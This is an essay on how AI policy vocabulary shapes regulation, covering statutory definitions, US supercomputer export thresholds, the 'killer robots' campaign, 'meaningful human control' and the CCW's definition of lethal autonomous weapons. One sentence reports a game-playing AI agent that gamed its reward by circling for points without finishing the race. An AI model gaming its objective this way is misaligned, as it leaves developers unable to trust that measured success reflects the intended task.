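# How contested terms shape which AI risks regulators address

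## How the name of a risk can affect regulation

Much of the vocabulary of AI policy is still in dispute. Campaigners and diplomats use different names for the same weapons, "killer robots" and "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Legislators and companies use "foundation model", "general-purpose AI model" and "frontier model" for largely the same software. Some researchers want regulators to worry about "misalignment", a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Others put "algorithmic bias" first, meaning systematic unfair differences in how a system treats groups of people. Maas (2023), in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, counted 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI alone.

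None of this would matter much if governments first decided what to regulate and then picked a label. Sometimes they do exactly that. But a word can also get into the workings of a law or an agency and change the outcome, and it can do so by four routes:

- A definition fixes a law's scope, the set of systems, actors or harms that the law applies to. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars, one of the cases in *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, defined them so loosely that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance.
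- A title fixes an institution's mandate. The British government set up a "Frontier AI Taskforce", and its job was to evaluate risks from the most advanced AI.
- A shared word lets a coalition form. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft compete with one another, yet they founded a joint safety initiative under the name "Frontier Model Forum".
- A word makes a concern sound credible or not. Officials who hear "superintelligence" as science fiction may put off acting on it, and Maas points out that this can happen even if they are mistaken.

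Anyone can check scope and mandate in published texts. Effects on credibility are harder to measure because they happen in people's minds. A framing effect is a change in people's judgement caused by how something is described, when the facts stay the same. Measuring one properly takes an experiment in which similar groups read different wordings. Even wording that isn't loaded can affect judgement. Maas cites work by Murdick and colleagues, who found that an analyst's definition of "AI research" affects which metrics the analyst uses, and therefore which country seems to be ahead.

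Coalitions often depend on vagueness. Diplomats use the term constructive ambiguity for wording that negotiators deliberately leave open so that parties with different aims can agree to it. Unplanned vagueness can have the same effect. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) quotes the researcher Philip Agre, who thought that the lack of a precise definition had probably helped AI to grow as a field. Vagueness can cause problems later, when somebody has to apply the text. In the international talks on autonomous weapons, disagreement over what counts as one became a major barrier to consensus. Keller (2024), in *Beyond the Buzz*, worries that borrowed industry metaphors will similarly lead governments to found AI institutions with ill-defined missions, though he names no institution where this has happened.

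### What a legal definition does

A statutory definition is the meaning a term has within a particular law, which can differ greatly from ordinary usage. Department of Justice Canada's *Definitions*, a guide for lawyers who draft federal legislation, classifies definitions by their effect on the ordinary meaning. A delimiting definition is exhaustive, so the law excludes anything the definition doesn't cover. It normally begins with "means", as in "vessel" means a boat, ship or craft for navigation in, on, through or immediately above water. An extending definition begins with "includes" and adds something the word would not normally cover, as when "servant" includes an agent. A narrowing definition removes something, such as certain partnerships from "corporation". Drafters can also combine the types, for example by defining "wages" to include every form of pay for work but not tips.

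The Canadian guide advises against stretching words too far. Its example of what to avoid is from Canada's own Criminal Code, which defines "cattle" to include horses, mules, pigs, sheep and goats. The definition is odd but legally effective, because a statute can give a word a meaning it doesn't ordinarily have. When a law leaves a term undefined, however, courts in many countries go by ordinary usage. Maas notes that the ordinary meaning of "advanced AI" or "frontier AI" may not be the one specialists had in mind.

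AI is particularly hard for drafters to define because many existing definitions serve other purposes. Maas distinguishes three kinds of definition. Engineers define AI to build it, and they want to settle which methods and long-term goals belong to their field. Social scientists define it to study its effects, so they tend to count the developers and maintainers around the software as part of AI. Regulators need a description that lets a company determine whether the law applies to it, ideally before the company releases anything. "A machine that really thinks" might work as a research goal, but an inspector could not use it to decide which systems the law covers.

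Two technical terms, "model" and "system", strongly affect which risks recent laws address. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of trained parameters, which are the numbers adjusted in training, and an architecture, which is the mathematical structure that contains them. A system is the model plus everything around it, including an interface for inputs and outputs. ChatGPT is a system, and in early 2023 the model inside it was GPT-3.5. The distinction mattered when Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT that year over the personal data used to train it. OpenAI restored the service by adding disclosures, but the data may by then have been embedded in the model, which the disclosures did not change.

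The other term is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Some rules use a compute threshold to identify the most capable models. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to AI Governance* objects that bias, unreliable answers and disinformation arise in models far below such thresholds. If that is right, a legislature that uses compute to define what it regulates has already partly chosen which risks it will address.

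### Do researchers and policymakers mean the same thing by "AI"?

Krafft and colleagues compared how AI researchers and policy documents define AI. In May and July 2019 they surveyed samples of 98 and 86 researchers, recruited mainly through international and university mailing lists. They also took 40 English-language policy documents from an inventory of AI ethics guidelines by governments, non-governmental organisations and companies. They classified the definitions using a scheme from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, based on whether a definition measures machines against humans or an ideal of rational performance, and whether it concerns thinking or behaviour. The Alan Turing Institute's definition, about making computers do what takes intelligence in people, counts as human-based, while a European Commission definition, about systems that analyse their environment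 and act to achieve specific goals, counts as based on the rational ideal.

Researchers tended to prefer ideal-type definitions. Of the 18 who wrote their own definition, 72% gave one of this type, and in the second survey 65% chose an ideal-type example as the best available. In the policy documents, 57% of definitions compared machines with humans. A cruder check found a similar difference, as the word "human" appeared in 28% of the researchers' definitions and 62% of those in the documents. Fifteen of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

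Differences in how people define AI could affect the regulation of ordinary technology. In the survey, 80% of researchers agreed at least somewhat that automated licence plate readers, which police already use, are AI, but earlier work on city surveillance policy had found that government employees did not consider them AI. Researchers also disagreed more about distant harms than present ones. Most considered oppression and discrimination (83%) and economic inequality (82%) relevant to AI, while 42% considered existential threats to humanity relevant. Krafft and colleagues infer that defining AI by comparison with humans may lead regulators to focus on hypothetical machines rather than those in use.

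That inference goes further than the data. The study covers just eighteen written definitions, and its two coders initially agreed on only 56% of them. The team relied on documents instead of interviewing policymakers. More importantly, the study does not identify any law whose drafters neglected an existing system because they used a human-like definition. Nevada's driverless-car statute had the opposite problem. It defined artificial intelligence in very human-like terms, as the use of computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings", and it covered too many cars already on sale.

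Governments have moved towards the kind of AI definition that Krafft and colleagues recommended. The researchers favoured an OECD definition, which describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. That definition clearly covers a licence plate reader. By 2026, Sun and colleagues had reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that most regulatory and standards definitions descend from the OECD's work. They also found that the OECD's later changes had made the conceptual ambiguities worse.

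### When a legal term stops tracking its purpose

Legislators can rarely regulate a danger directly, so they regulate something they can measure. A 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, for example, is a proxy for safe driving. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* borrows its title from AI research, where designers also rely on proxies. In 2016, OpenAI researchers rewarded an AI agent for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle endlessly, collecting bonuses and crashing into other boats, without finishing the race. Governance misspecification occurs when a legal rule relies on a proxy that does not match the rule's purpose, or stops matching it, and the rule becomes ineffective or harmful. Such a rule may be underinclusive, missing things it should cover, or overinclusive, like the Nevada law, which the legislature had to repeal and replace.

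American export controls on powerful computers were meant to keep certain countries from getting machines that would help them design missiles and nuclear weapons. The controls used speed as a proxy, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1991, the law defined a "supercomputer" as any computer that reached 195 MTOPS. This measures the rate at which a machine can operate, whereas training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model.

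Commercial machines soon overtook that figure. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a February rule, raised the threshold for a "supercomputer" to 1,500 MTOPS. In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers and set a limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Israel. That limit rose to 12,300 under a revision announced in 1999, to 20,000 and then 28,000 in 2000, to 85,000 in January 2001 and to 190,000 in January 2002. *Export Controls* (2002), a report from Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted seven revisions since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold increase.

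Raising the limit did not fix the measure's flaws. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) had already called the system ineffective because a buyer could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. Clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the licence limit was 28,000. Government experts and industry representatives told the auditors that MTOPS was outdated and invalid, but the government kept it until April 2006. It then adopted a formula that gives the specialised processors in high-end supercomputers three times the weight of ordinary ones. The new formula still did not address clusters. *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, explains that computers joined by a common network such as Ethernet count as no more powerful than the fastest one among them.

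The threshold probably stopped reflecting national security concerns partly because chips got faster and partly because the people who sold computers wanted it higher. According to GAO's 2002 audit, the White House justified raising it to 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that ten named companies would soon be selling machines that powerful. GAO contacted all ten and found only one that was making them. The revision had started with a letter from a computer-industry coalition, and Defense Department officials said the level was based on the market and on what the administration believed it could control, not on the machines' military uses. Agencies also disagreed about clusters of linked computers. The State Department thought clusters had made control hopeless, while a Defense analysis concluded that a cluster could not match a single high-performance computer.

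### Perhaps the words only follow

On a more hard-headed view of politics, interests and events decide policy, and the wording follows. An accident, a war or a trade dispute creates demand for a rule, the strongest parties settle how far it should go, and a lawyer then finds language to fit. A statute can define pigs as cattle, so a determined majority can cover whatever it wants, regardless of the term. If the wording covers the wrong things, the legislature amends it, as Nevada's did. The different vocabularies of people who favour strict rules and those who oppose them don't prove that vocabulary affects policy, because people pick words that suit the position they already hold.

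This view explains a lot, but it doesn't easily explain cases in which a powerful interest loses because of a definition. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 put royalties on equipment for making digital copies of music, but its definition of a "digital musical recording" excluded computer hard drives. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, the court held that the device fell outside the Act. The judges acknowledged that their reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act" but adopted it because the text was plain. The law was obsolete less than six years after it passed, though Congress could have amended it. Somebody may have lobbied for the hard-drive exclusion, which would fit the view, but they would hardly have had MP3 players in mind in 1992.

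Neither view will be right every time, and three tests help to sort the cases.

1. Did the wording change before the policy did? If officials had settled the policy before anyone adopted the new word, the word did not cause it. The reverse order proves less, since something else, such as an election, may have changed both.
2. Did scope change when the word did? An agency can take a new name and keep its old staff, budget and duties.
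3. Did actors spend bargaining effort on the word? Lobbyists and diplomats have limited time, and a long fight over a term suggests that they expect it to cost or earn them something. They can be wrong about that, or may simply care about the symbolism.

The timing of the export controls supports the sceptics. According to a September 1993 news report, *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers*, the administration announced exactly the levels that industry lobbyists had sought, including a new definition of "supercomputer" at 2,000 MTOPS. The rule that redefined the term, at 1,500 MTOPS, came five months later. The scope of the controls changed with the thresholds. At a U.S. Senate hearing, Senator Thad Cochran said that the loosening announced in October 1995 had cut individual licences for supercomputer exports by almost 90 percent. The lobbyists bargained over the threshold,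 in six weeks of meetings that went up to the commerce secretary and the president, but the word "supercomputer" stayed in the regulations throughout. In February 1994 its legal meaning went from 195 MTOPS to 1,500.

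## "Killer robots" and "meaningful human control" as campaign terms

Computer makers got export controls loosened without changing the word "supercomputer". Opponents of autonomous weapons, by contrast, had no rule to amend, so they had to persuade governments to write one. An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that selects and attacks targets by itself once somebody has switched it on. The opponents campaigned to stop what they called "killer robots" and to keep what they called "meaningful human control".

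Academics used the term "killer robots" years before any campaign did. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who would be responsible when an autonomous weapon took part in an atrocity. That August, Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, warned in the Guardian of a robot arms race and called for international legislation. The Kurzweil Library's *Robot wars are a reality* (2007) records his complaint that the machines were "not bright enough to be called stupid".

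Sharkey went to the press because armed forces were using unmanned vehicles for killing as well as surveillance, according to Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009), which also mentions his article "March of the killer robots". Journalists didn't always take him seriously. Before his 2008 speech about terrorists with robots, The Register's *AI prof* (2008) announced "another robopocalypse warning" and advised readers to flee for their lives.

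### Why disarmament groups took up the issue

For years, the big humanitarian organisations ignored autonomous weapons. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who had followed the issue since 2007, described this in a Duck of Minerva blog post introducing her book on how advocacy networks choose their causes. Academics had been raising the alarm since 2004. In 2009, staff at mainstream disarmament groups replied that war zones held far more serious threats and that nobody had yet built these weapons. One said, "You don't need a norm for science fiction." As late as spring 2011, no non-governmental organisation formally had the issue on its agenda.

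In a keynote speech late that year, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, acknowledged the ethical problems. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published a 50-page report, *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*. In its press release, Human Rights Watch (2012) urged governments to ban "fully autonomous weapons" pre-emptively and noted that people sometimes called them "killer robots". Within a month, nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign. The campaign launched in London in April 2013, and 29 organisations had signed up by mid-May.

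Carpenter calls the mechanism "agenda-vetting". However hard its first supporters work, a new cause rarely spreads until it is adopted by one of the few organisations that are central to the network of advocacy groups and have access to governments. These gatekeepers consider a cause's merits, but also how it would affect their relations with other groups and fit with issues already on the agenda. For autonomous weapons, Carpenter thought it mattered how people linked them to drones, and how both issues connected to specialists in conflict prevention and humanitarian law. Merit alone would not easily explain the choice of autonomous weapons as a cause. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, she asks why campaigners picked a weapon that didn't exist over depleted uranium, which reportedly harms thousands of people, or drones, which the public already cared about.

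Her account suggests that the name "killer robots" did little to persuade these organisations to take up the issue. The term had been in print for five years with almost no effect on them, and they took up the issue when the ICRC and Human Rights Watch did. If anything, the term's science-fiction associations had put them off.

The name may have been more useful once the coalition existed. According to Human Rights Watch (2013), its members included veterans of the campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, as well as specialists in robotics, development, human rights and women's empowerment. Groups that different probably found it easier to unite behind a slogan than behind a technical definition, though nobody knows how many would have joined a campaign against "fully autonomous weapons". A decade after the launch, the Harvard Law School International Human Rights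 Clinic counted more than 200 member organisations from 70 countries. It also counted 86 states in favour of a binding treaty and gave the campaign much of the credit, but it is a long-standing partner of the campaign.

The veterans also brought their methods. Rosert and Sauer argue in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* that the campaign modelled its strategy on earlier disarmament successes and didn't adapt it to this issue. They thought the strategy unlikely to produce a treaty in the campaign's chosen forum, the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where states decide by consensus. Autonomy is a capability that engineers can add to many kinds of weapon, but a phrase like "killer robots" makes it sound like an object, such as a landmine, that a treaty can name and an army can destroy.

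Over time, campaigners used the term "killer robots" to cover other concerns. Human Rights Watch (2021) argued that data sets tend to disfavour disadvantaged groups, so a weapon that attacks people who match a profile could reproduce that bias with lethal results. New Zealand had already said at the UN talks that algorithms had led to bias in civilian life. The Stop Killer Robots website now has pages on "Race & killer robots" and "Gender & killer robots", both linked from its November 2026 news item *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Another page covers "digital dehumanisation", the idea that technology devalues people by reducing them to data. This idea applies to facial recognition as much as to missiles and gives groups that don't work on arms a reason to take part.

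The diplomats did not widen their agenda to match. *Disarmament is Always the Smartest Choice* (Varella, 2025), a Women's International League for Peace and Freedom report on the talks that March, still listed human rights and police use among the subjects missing from the debate.

### The case against the name

The argument that "killer robots" makes regulation harder has three steps.

1. The phrase makes people picture humanlike machines from films.
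2. Such machines belong to the future, so a government can truthfully say that it has none.
3. Diplomats then discuss imaginary weapons, and the rules they write miss systems already in service.

There is decent evidence that people associate "killer robots" with films. Disarmament professionals and journalists both made the association unprompted, and the campaign sometimes encouraged it. In *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter (2016) studied the campaign's relationship with science fiction through interviews and observation at campaign events. She cites two 2014 pieces by the campaigner Mary Wareham, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots".

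The idea that the weapons lay in the future also came from the campaigners. Human Rights Watch called them "future weapons" in 2012, and Stop Killer Robots' *Losing Humanity*, a summary of the report, repeats a forecast that they could arrive within 20 to 30 years. A campaign for a pre-emptive ban could hardly avoid describing the weapons this way. Such a ban had a precedent, since states had banned blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone used them in war.

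Some governments favored definitions that covered only future weapons. Britain preferred one that required a machine to understand "higher-level intent and direction". *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, a brief from the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS), objected that no such machine existed, so the definition limited the debate to future weapons and ignored those already in use. Ray Acheson (2016), in *What we talk about when we talk about autonomous weapons*, suspected several delegations of choosing definitions so futuristic that they would never affect any weapon those states might develop.

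But neither complaint is really about the slogan. A ministry that wants a narrow definition can write one whatever campaigners call the weapons, and British officials had not been misled by films. In a 2011 doctrine note, published a year before *Losing Humanity*, the defence ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors. The ministry considered this legal if the controlling system properly assessed the requirements of the laws of war. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) quotes the note at length.

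The worry about existing systems is more serious. Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law, pointed out in the same paper that some weapons, such as ship-mounted anti-missile systems and "sensor fuzed" munitions, already attack automatically when their sensors detect certain signs of a target. Few people would call a gun that shoots down missiles a killer robot, so anyone who used the phrase to decide what a treaty should cover would probably leave it out.

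One campaigner, Sharkey (2012), insisted in *America’s mindless killer robots must be stopped* that the robots he meant were mindless machines, nothing like the Terminator. That describes the technology fairly, but he had to say it because readers were picturing the Terminator.

The campaigners' legal proposals don't rely on the slogan "killer robots". In 2013 the campaign wanted a comprehensive ban on fully autonomous weapons. In 2021 Human Rights Watch, its main coordinator, proposed a treaty covering every weapon that selects and engages targets based on sensor inputs, which is broad enough to include systems already in service. The treaty would ban weapons that target people and those that operate without meaningful human control, and it would regulate the rest. Both the scope and the remedy had changed while the campaign kept its name, so the name doesn't seem to have constrained the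 policy much, even among the people who chose it.

Events have also weakened the objection. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) states that armies are now deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine. Governments can still deny that a particular weapon is "fully" autonomous, but they can no longer easily dismiss the subject as fiction. This does not show whether the phrase itself changes anyone's opinion.

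### Who says "killer robots" in 2026

By 2026, the phrase "killer robots" appeared mostly in names and headlines. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) uses it in the title but refers to "autonomous weapons" in the summary. The campaign Stop Killer Robots also uses "autonomous weapons" throughout its August 2026 recommendations to governments.

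News outlets differ in how they use "killer robots". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) omits the quotation marks and adds "AI". The headline of Stanciuc's *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026), on the technology site The Next Web, keeps the quotation marks. *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026), on the justice news site JusticeInfo, also keeps them in its headline but switches to "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)" in its summary.

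Diplomats use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). In November 2013, 117 states agreed to hold a meeting on the subject, which Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* rather warily describes as "what they refer to as lethal autonomous weapons systems". The ICRC omits "lethal" and uses "autonomous weapon systems" for weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention.

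The campaign therefore got its subject onto the UN agenda within a year of *Losing Humanity*, but states chose their own name for it. Eighty-seven nations attended the May 2014 meeting, which UN staff called a record for such a meeting. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2014) described it as the first multilateral meeting on "killer robots", though the official mandate used only the diplomats' term.

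### "Meaningful human control"

The campaigners' other phrase got much further into the diplomacy. Article 36 coined it in response to a British promise. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". The group compared this with the 2011 doctrine note, which had accepted that an aircraft might lawfully fire without any human authorising the attack. If both statements were British policy, then "human control" might mean only that somebody had set the parameters of the mission beforehand. Article 36 asked the government to commit itself to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and listed minimum requirements:

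- Information: the operator and planners know enough about the target area, the reason for suggesting each target, the objectives of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon.
- Action: a person has to do something positive to start the attack.
- Accountability: those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

The words "individual attacks" had a legal purpose, because the laws of war require people to judge certain things about each attack, such as whether the target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Article 36 (2016) feared that autonomy would stretch the meaning of "an attack" until a single decision covered a machine's operations over a wide area for a long time. It argued that, in equally complex environments, a larger area or a longer duration always means less control, because the commander can predict less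 of what will happen.

Article 36 deliberately left "meaningful" open to interpretation. It started from two premises that it expected most people to accept. The first was that a machine applying force with no human control is unacceptable. The second was that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, isn't in control. Article 36 concluded that some substantial amount of control was necessary, and it used "meaningful" to stand for that amount until states could agree on it. The group called the phrase "a space for discussion and negotiation".

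States quickly took an interest in meaningful human control, and by May 2014 it had become a major theme of the UN talks (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015). Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) attribute this to the phrase being easy to understand and having a "constructive ambiguity" that helped dialogue. The phrase also let delegates avoid arguing over where automation ends and autonomy begins. A government could endorse meaningful human control without admitting that any of its own weapons were autonomous or committing to a ban.

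As the phrase spread, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that people were dropping "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether humans were supposed to control the weapon system, its critical functions, or each attack. These can differ in practice, since an operator who can switch a weapon off has some control over the system without having judged any particular attack. A November 2014 post on Duck of Minerva called the concept a rallying point but acknowledged that neither "control" nor "meaningful" had a clear definition.

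Campaigners then used the phrase to define the weapons themselves. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) defines fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Article 36 suggested defining the diplomats' term in much the same way. This avoided specifying how intelligent a machine had to be, the requirement that had made the British definition so narrow. But it also made the scope of any ban depend on the word "meaningful", which nobody had defined.

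### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

Acheson records that in 2016 the United States spoke instead of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", rejected any single standard for human control and asked for "flexible policy standards". According to DIIS, the US and others argued that people would always be involved in programming a weapon, selecting its types of targets and deciding when to deploy it. The difference between judgement and control matters because someone can exercise judgement at all of those points and still have no say over an individual attack.

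Other critics found "meaningful" vague. Article 36 replied, correctly, that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states worked out what control required. It also suspected that some diplomats disliked the phrase because states hadn't come up with it. But the group still preferred some adjectives to others, and it gave "appropriate" as an example of a word that was too tied to context.

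By March 2025 the draft text from the chair of the UN expert group referred to "context-appropriate human control and judgment". This looks like a compromise. It combines the campaigners' "control" with the American "judgment", and "context-appropriate" is much closer to the American "appropriate" than to the campaigners' "meaningful". Varella reports that most delegations wanted to keep this phrase or something similar, while others wanted to delete it. The US argued in the debate that autonomous functions could save civilians and that refusing to use a computer that did so would be less ethical. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots still recommended the draft as a basis for negotiations. It thought the text could support rules on meaningful human control, but warned that states were playing down the idea's wider importance as they concentrated on compliance with international law.

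The ambiguity of "meaningful human control" can't explain much of the basic agreement that humans should keep some control. A US directive of November 2012 already required human involvement in most decisions to use lethal force, and the British promise came before Article 36's paper. States still disagreed about how much control was enough and when a person had to exercise it, and the phrase let them leave those questions open. Varella describes the March 2025 discussion as one of the most in-depth in years and says that some participants had waited more than a decade for it, but she also found states repeating many of their early arguments about terms.

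So the ambiguity mostly postponed the dispute, but the delay may not have done much harm. During those years support for a binding treaty grew from the 86 states the Harvard clinic counted to the 130 the campaign claimed in August 2026, and governments probably found a vague standard easier to support than a strict one. A precise definition in 2014 would have needed the support of the states least willing to accept any new rule. India, Russia and the United States were still arguing in 2021 that existing law was sufficient, and under the CCW's consensus rule any one of them could block a treaty, however it described human control.

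## "Lethal autonomous weapons systems" as a treaty definition

A treaty that requires human control over certain weapons must define which weapons it covers. States meeting in Geneva worked on a definition for more than a decade and agreed on one in September 2026, but eleven weeks later they could not agree to negotiate a treaty.

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which had 128 states parties by then, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The CCW is a framework treaty, and its rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols, five so far, including one on blinding lasers. Between conferences, the parties leave the drafting on autonomous weapons to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Despite the group's name, national delegations conduct its discussions, under the CCW's consensus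 rule.

From 2024 the group worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The paragraph describing the weapons sets the scope of every rule that follows, but delegates called it a "characterisation" to make clear that later negotiators could change it.

### The words of the mandate

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes the 2013 mandate for the talks. Governments agreed to "discuss" questions about "emerging technologies" in the field of lethal autonomous weapons systems, bearing in mind the convention's "objectives and purposes". The mandate did not define the weapons and had little need to, since it only committed governments to talk. Once the talks were supposed to produce the elements of an agreement, delegations used individual words from the mandate to argue about what the agreement should cover.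 Most of the examples below come from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the morning meeting on 31 August 2026.

- "Discuss" is weaker than "negotiate". A new mandate in 2023 told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", but "without prejudging its nature", so a government could help to write the elements without accepting that they would ever bind it. Turkey insisted on keeping that qualifier.
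- "Emerging technologies" allowed China to argue that the talks should leave out weapons that have existed for a long time and that international law already regulates.
- "Lethal" was Russia's ground for saying that attacks which only damage infrastructure were none of the group's business.
- "Autonomous" raised the question of how much a person can decide in advance before the weapon stops counting as autonomous.
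- "Weapons systems" left it unclear which sensors, software and data links belong to the weapon. India worried that rules on components would hamper civilian technology.
- "Objectives and purposes" helped Israel, which had argued in March 2025 that covering non-lethal force would bring in law enforcement, a subject outside the CCW's remit.

### Early definitions

Governments initially disagreed widely on the definition. Heyns's 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, submitted to the UN Human Rights Council, used the term "lethal autonomous robotics" and applied the usual test of selecting and attacking targets without further human involvement. The 2012 US directive used nearly the same test, as did the ICRC, which called selecting and attacking the "critical functions".

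Other states picked tests that were much harder or much easier to meet. Britain's "higher-level intent" test was one of the harder ones. In 2018, China proposed five features: the weapon is lethal, acts without human involvement from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, attacks indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2016, Switzerland suggested that the term cover any weapon that partly or fully replaces a human in tasks governed by the laws of war, particularly targeting.

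The differences are easier to understand given what each state wanted to do with the definition. Few armies would buy a weapon that fits China's description, since nobody could switch it off, so a ban on such weapons would require them to give up very little. Switzerland favoured describing the weapons broadly, prohibiting some and regulating the rest, an approach that diplomats call "two-tiered". Its wording takes in a good deal of existing equipment, and a total ban on all of it would have been hopeless. States have a reason to define the weapons narrowly if they expect a ban, but can define them broadly if they expect regulation. In much of the later argument, delegations agreed that the paragraph itself banned nothing but still bargained as though it might.

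### Does the weapon have to kill?

The word "lethal" caused the most trouble. Several delegations wanted to delete it because the laws of war protect people against injury as well as death, and also protect civilian objects. Sierra Leone and the ICRC both said so at the meeting of 3 March 2025 (United Nations, *2nd Meeting*, 2025, automatic transcript). If the word had to stay, the ICRC wanted a note explaining that it meant the ability to injure or kill people, or to damage, destroy or "neutralise" objects, so the term would include weapons that cannot kill anyone.

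Israel wanted to keep "lethal" and leave it undefined, because earlier meetings had shown how little states agreed about what it meant. Greece called lethality a core element. The United States proposed a wider definition, which described lethal force as force capable of causing death but still counted a weapon if it was used to injure people or destroy objects. The Americans mainly objected to "neutralise", which they thought could extend the definition to cyber operations and electronic jamming.

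Austria's delegate said that "lethal" had previously mattered to five or six delegations and now mattered to many more, and he asked which weapons they were worried about. Switzerland was still asking a version of that question 17 months later.

The American idea went into the next draft almost unchanged. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, described a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The opening sentence mentioned death only in the word "lethal" in the weapon's name. Clause B stated that using such a system in a way that doesn't kill, for example to damage objects or cause injury, "does not exclude it from this characterization".

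Several states sought changes to that compromise when the group began its last week of meetings on 31 August 2026. With about 30 hours of meeting time left, delegates spent the whole first day on this one paragraph. Russia asked for the words "causing death to a person". China wanted the text to cover only weapons designed to kill people. The US, Israel and India preferred "with lethal force", and India was willing to give up clause B in return.

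In the fullest reply, Norway's delegate said that "lethal" describes a capacity at most, and that if the definition depended on actual deaths, no one could say whether a weapon counted until after it had fired. Norway also criticized testing what a weapon is designed for, because intent is hard to prove and most weapons are designed to produce a physical effect that has several uses. Switzerland added that such a test would shift attention from what a system can do to what its makers say it is for.

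In the afternoon the chair put "with lethal force" into the text anyway. According to the United Nations transcript, Panama asked whether the paragraph would now exclude an autonomous weapon if a civilian lost a limb to it, and the chair replied that he needed the phrase to get consensus. China wanted a narrower definition and proposed "designed primarily to cause death to persons", so that a device for marking or lighting up targets would not count just because it might hit someone. The chair answered with the example of the German 88-millimetre gun, which was built to shoot down aircraft but proved excellent against tanks. Even Russia had doubts about "lethal force", which international law does not define, and suggested "lethal consequences". Switzerland proposed "force", and the US said it could consider that. By evening the chair had two options left, "with lethal force" and "with force",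 and he invited delegations to discuss them informally.

On 4 September, the group adopted a sentence requiring that the weapon be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life" (paragraph 25 of its report, quoted in Aurel Sari, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). This wording is closer to Russia's "lethal consequences" than to either of the chair's options. Pakistan had warned that it would find wording about consequences difficult to support, and the chair himself had said it would be strange to describe a result that nobody can know in advance.

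The words "capable of" probably made the sentence acceptable. An army can judge before firing whether a weapon can kill, which meets part of Norway's objection. But the wording appears to exclude weapons that can only injure people or damage things, a result Switzerland and Panama had both argued against. That exclusion is odd for this convention, whose protocol on blinding lasers prohibits a weapon that doesn't kill.

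The word chosen in 2013 helped governments that wanted a narrow scope. Russia, South Korea and Ukraine all argued from the mandate that the group's text should include "lethal" because its name did. If the name had been different, governments that wanted a narrow scope would no doubt have looked for another argument. But the name gave them a good one, and their opponents had to explain why a group on lethal weapons should deal with any others.

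### "Identify, select and engage"

Early definitions mentioned two functions, selecting a target and attacking it. By March 2025 the draft had three (identifying, selecting and engaging a target), but it joined the first two with "and/or", so a weapon might qualify without performing them all. Israel, Singapore and South Korea said they wanted all three to be compulsory. Israel gave the example of a missile that a person launches towards a specific target and that then homes in on a signal. The missile identifies and engages the target, but a person selects it. Armies have had such missiles for decades and, in Israel's view, they raise no real issue of autonomy.

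Brazil had the opposite concern, that the definition would cover too few weapons. It said a rule requiring all three functions would exclude almost every existing loitering munition if a person did even token identification beforehand. Loitering munitions are small armed aircraft that circle over an area until they find something to attack.

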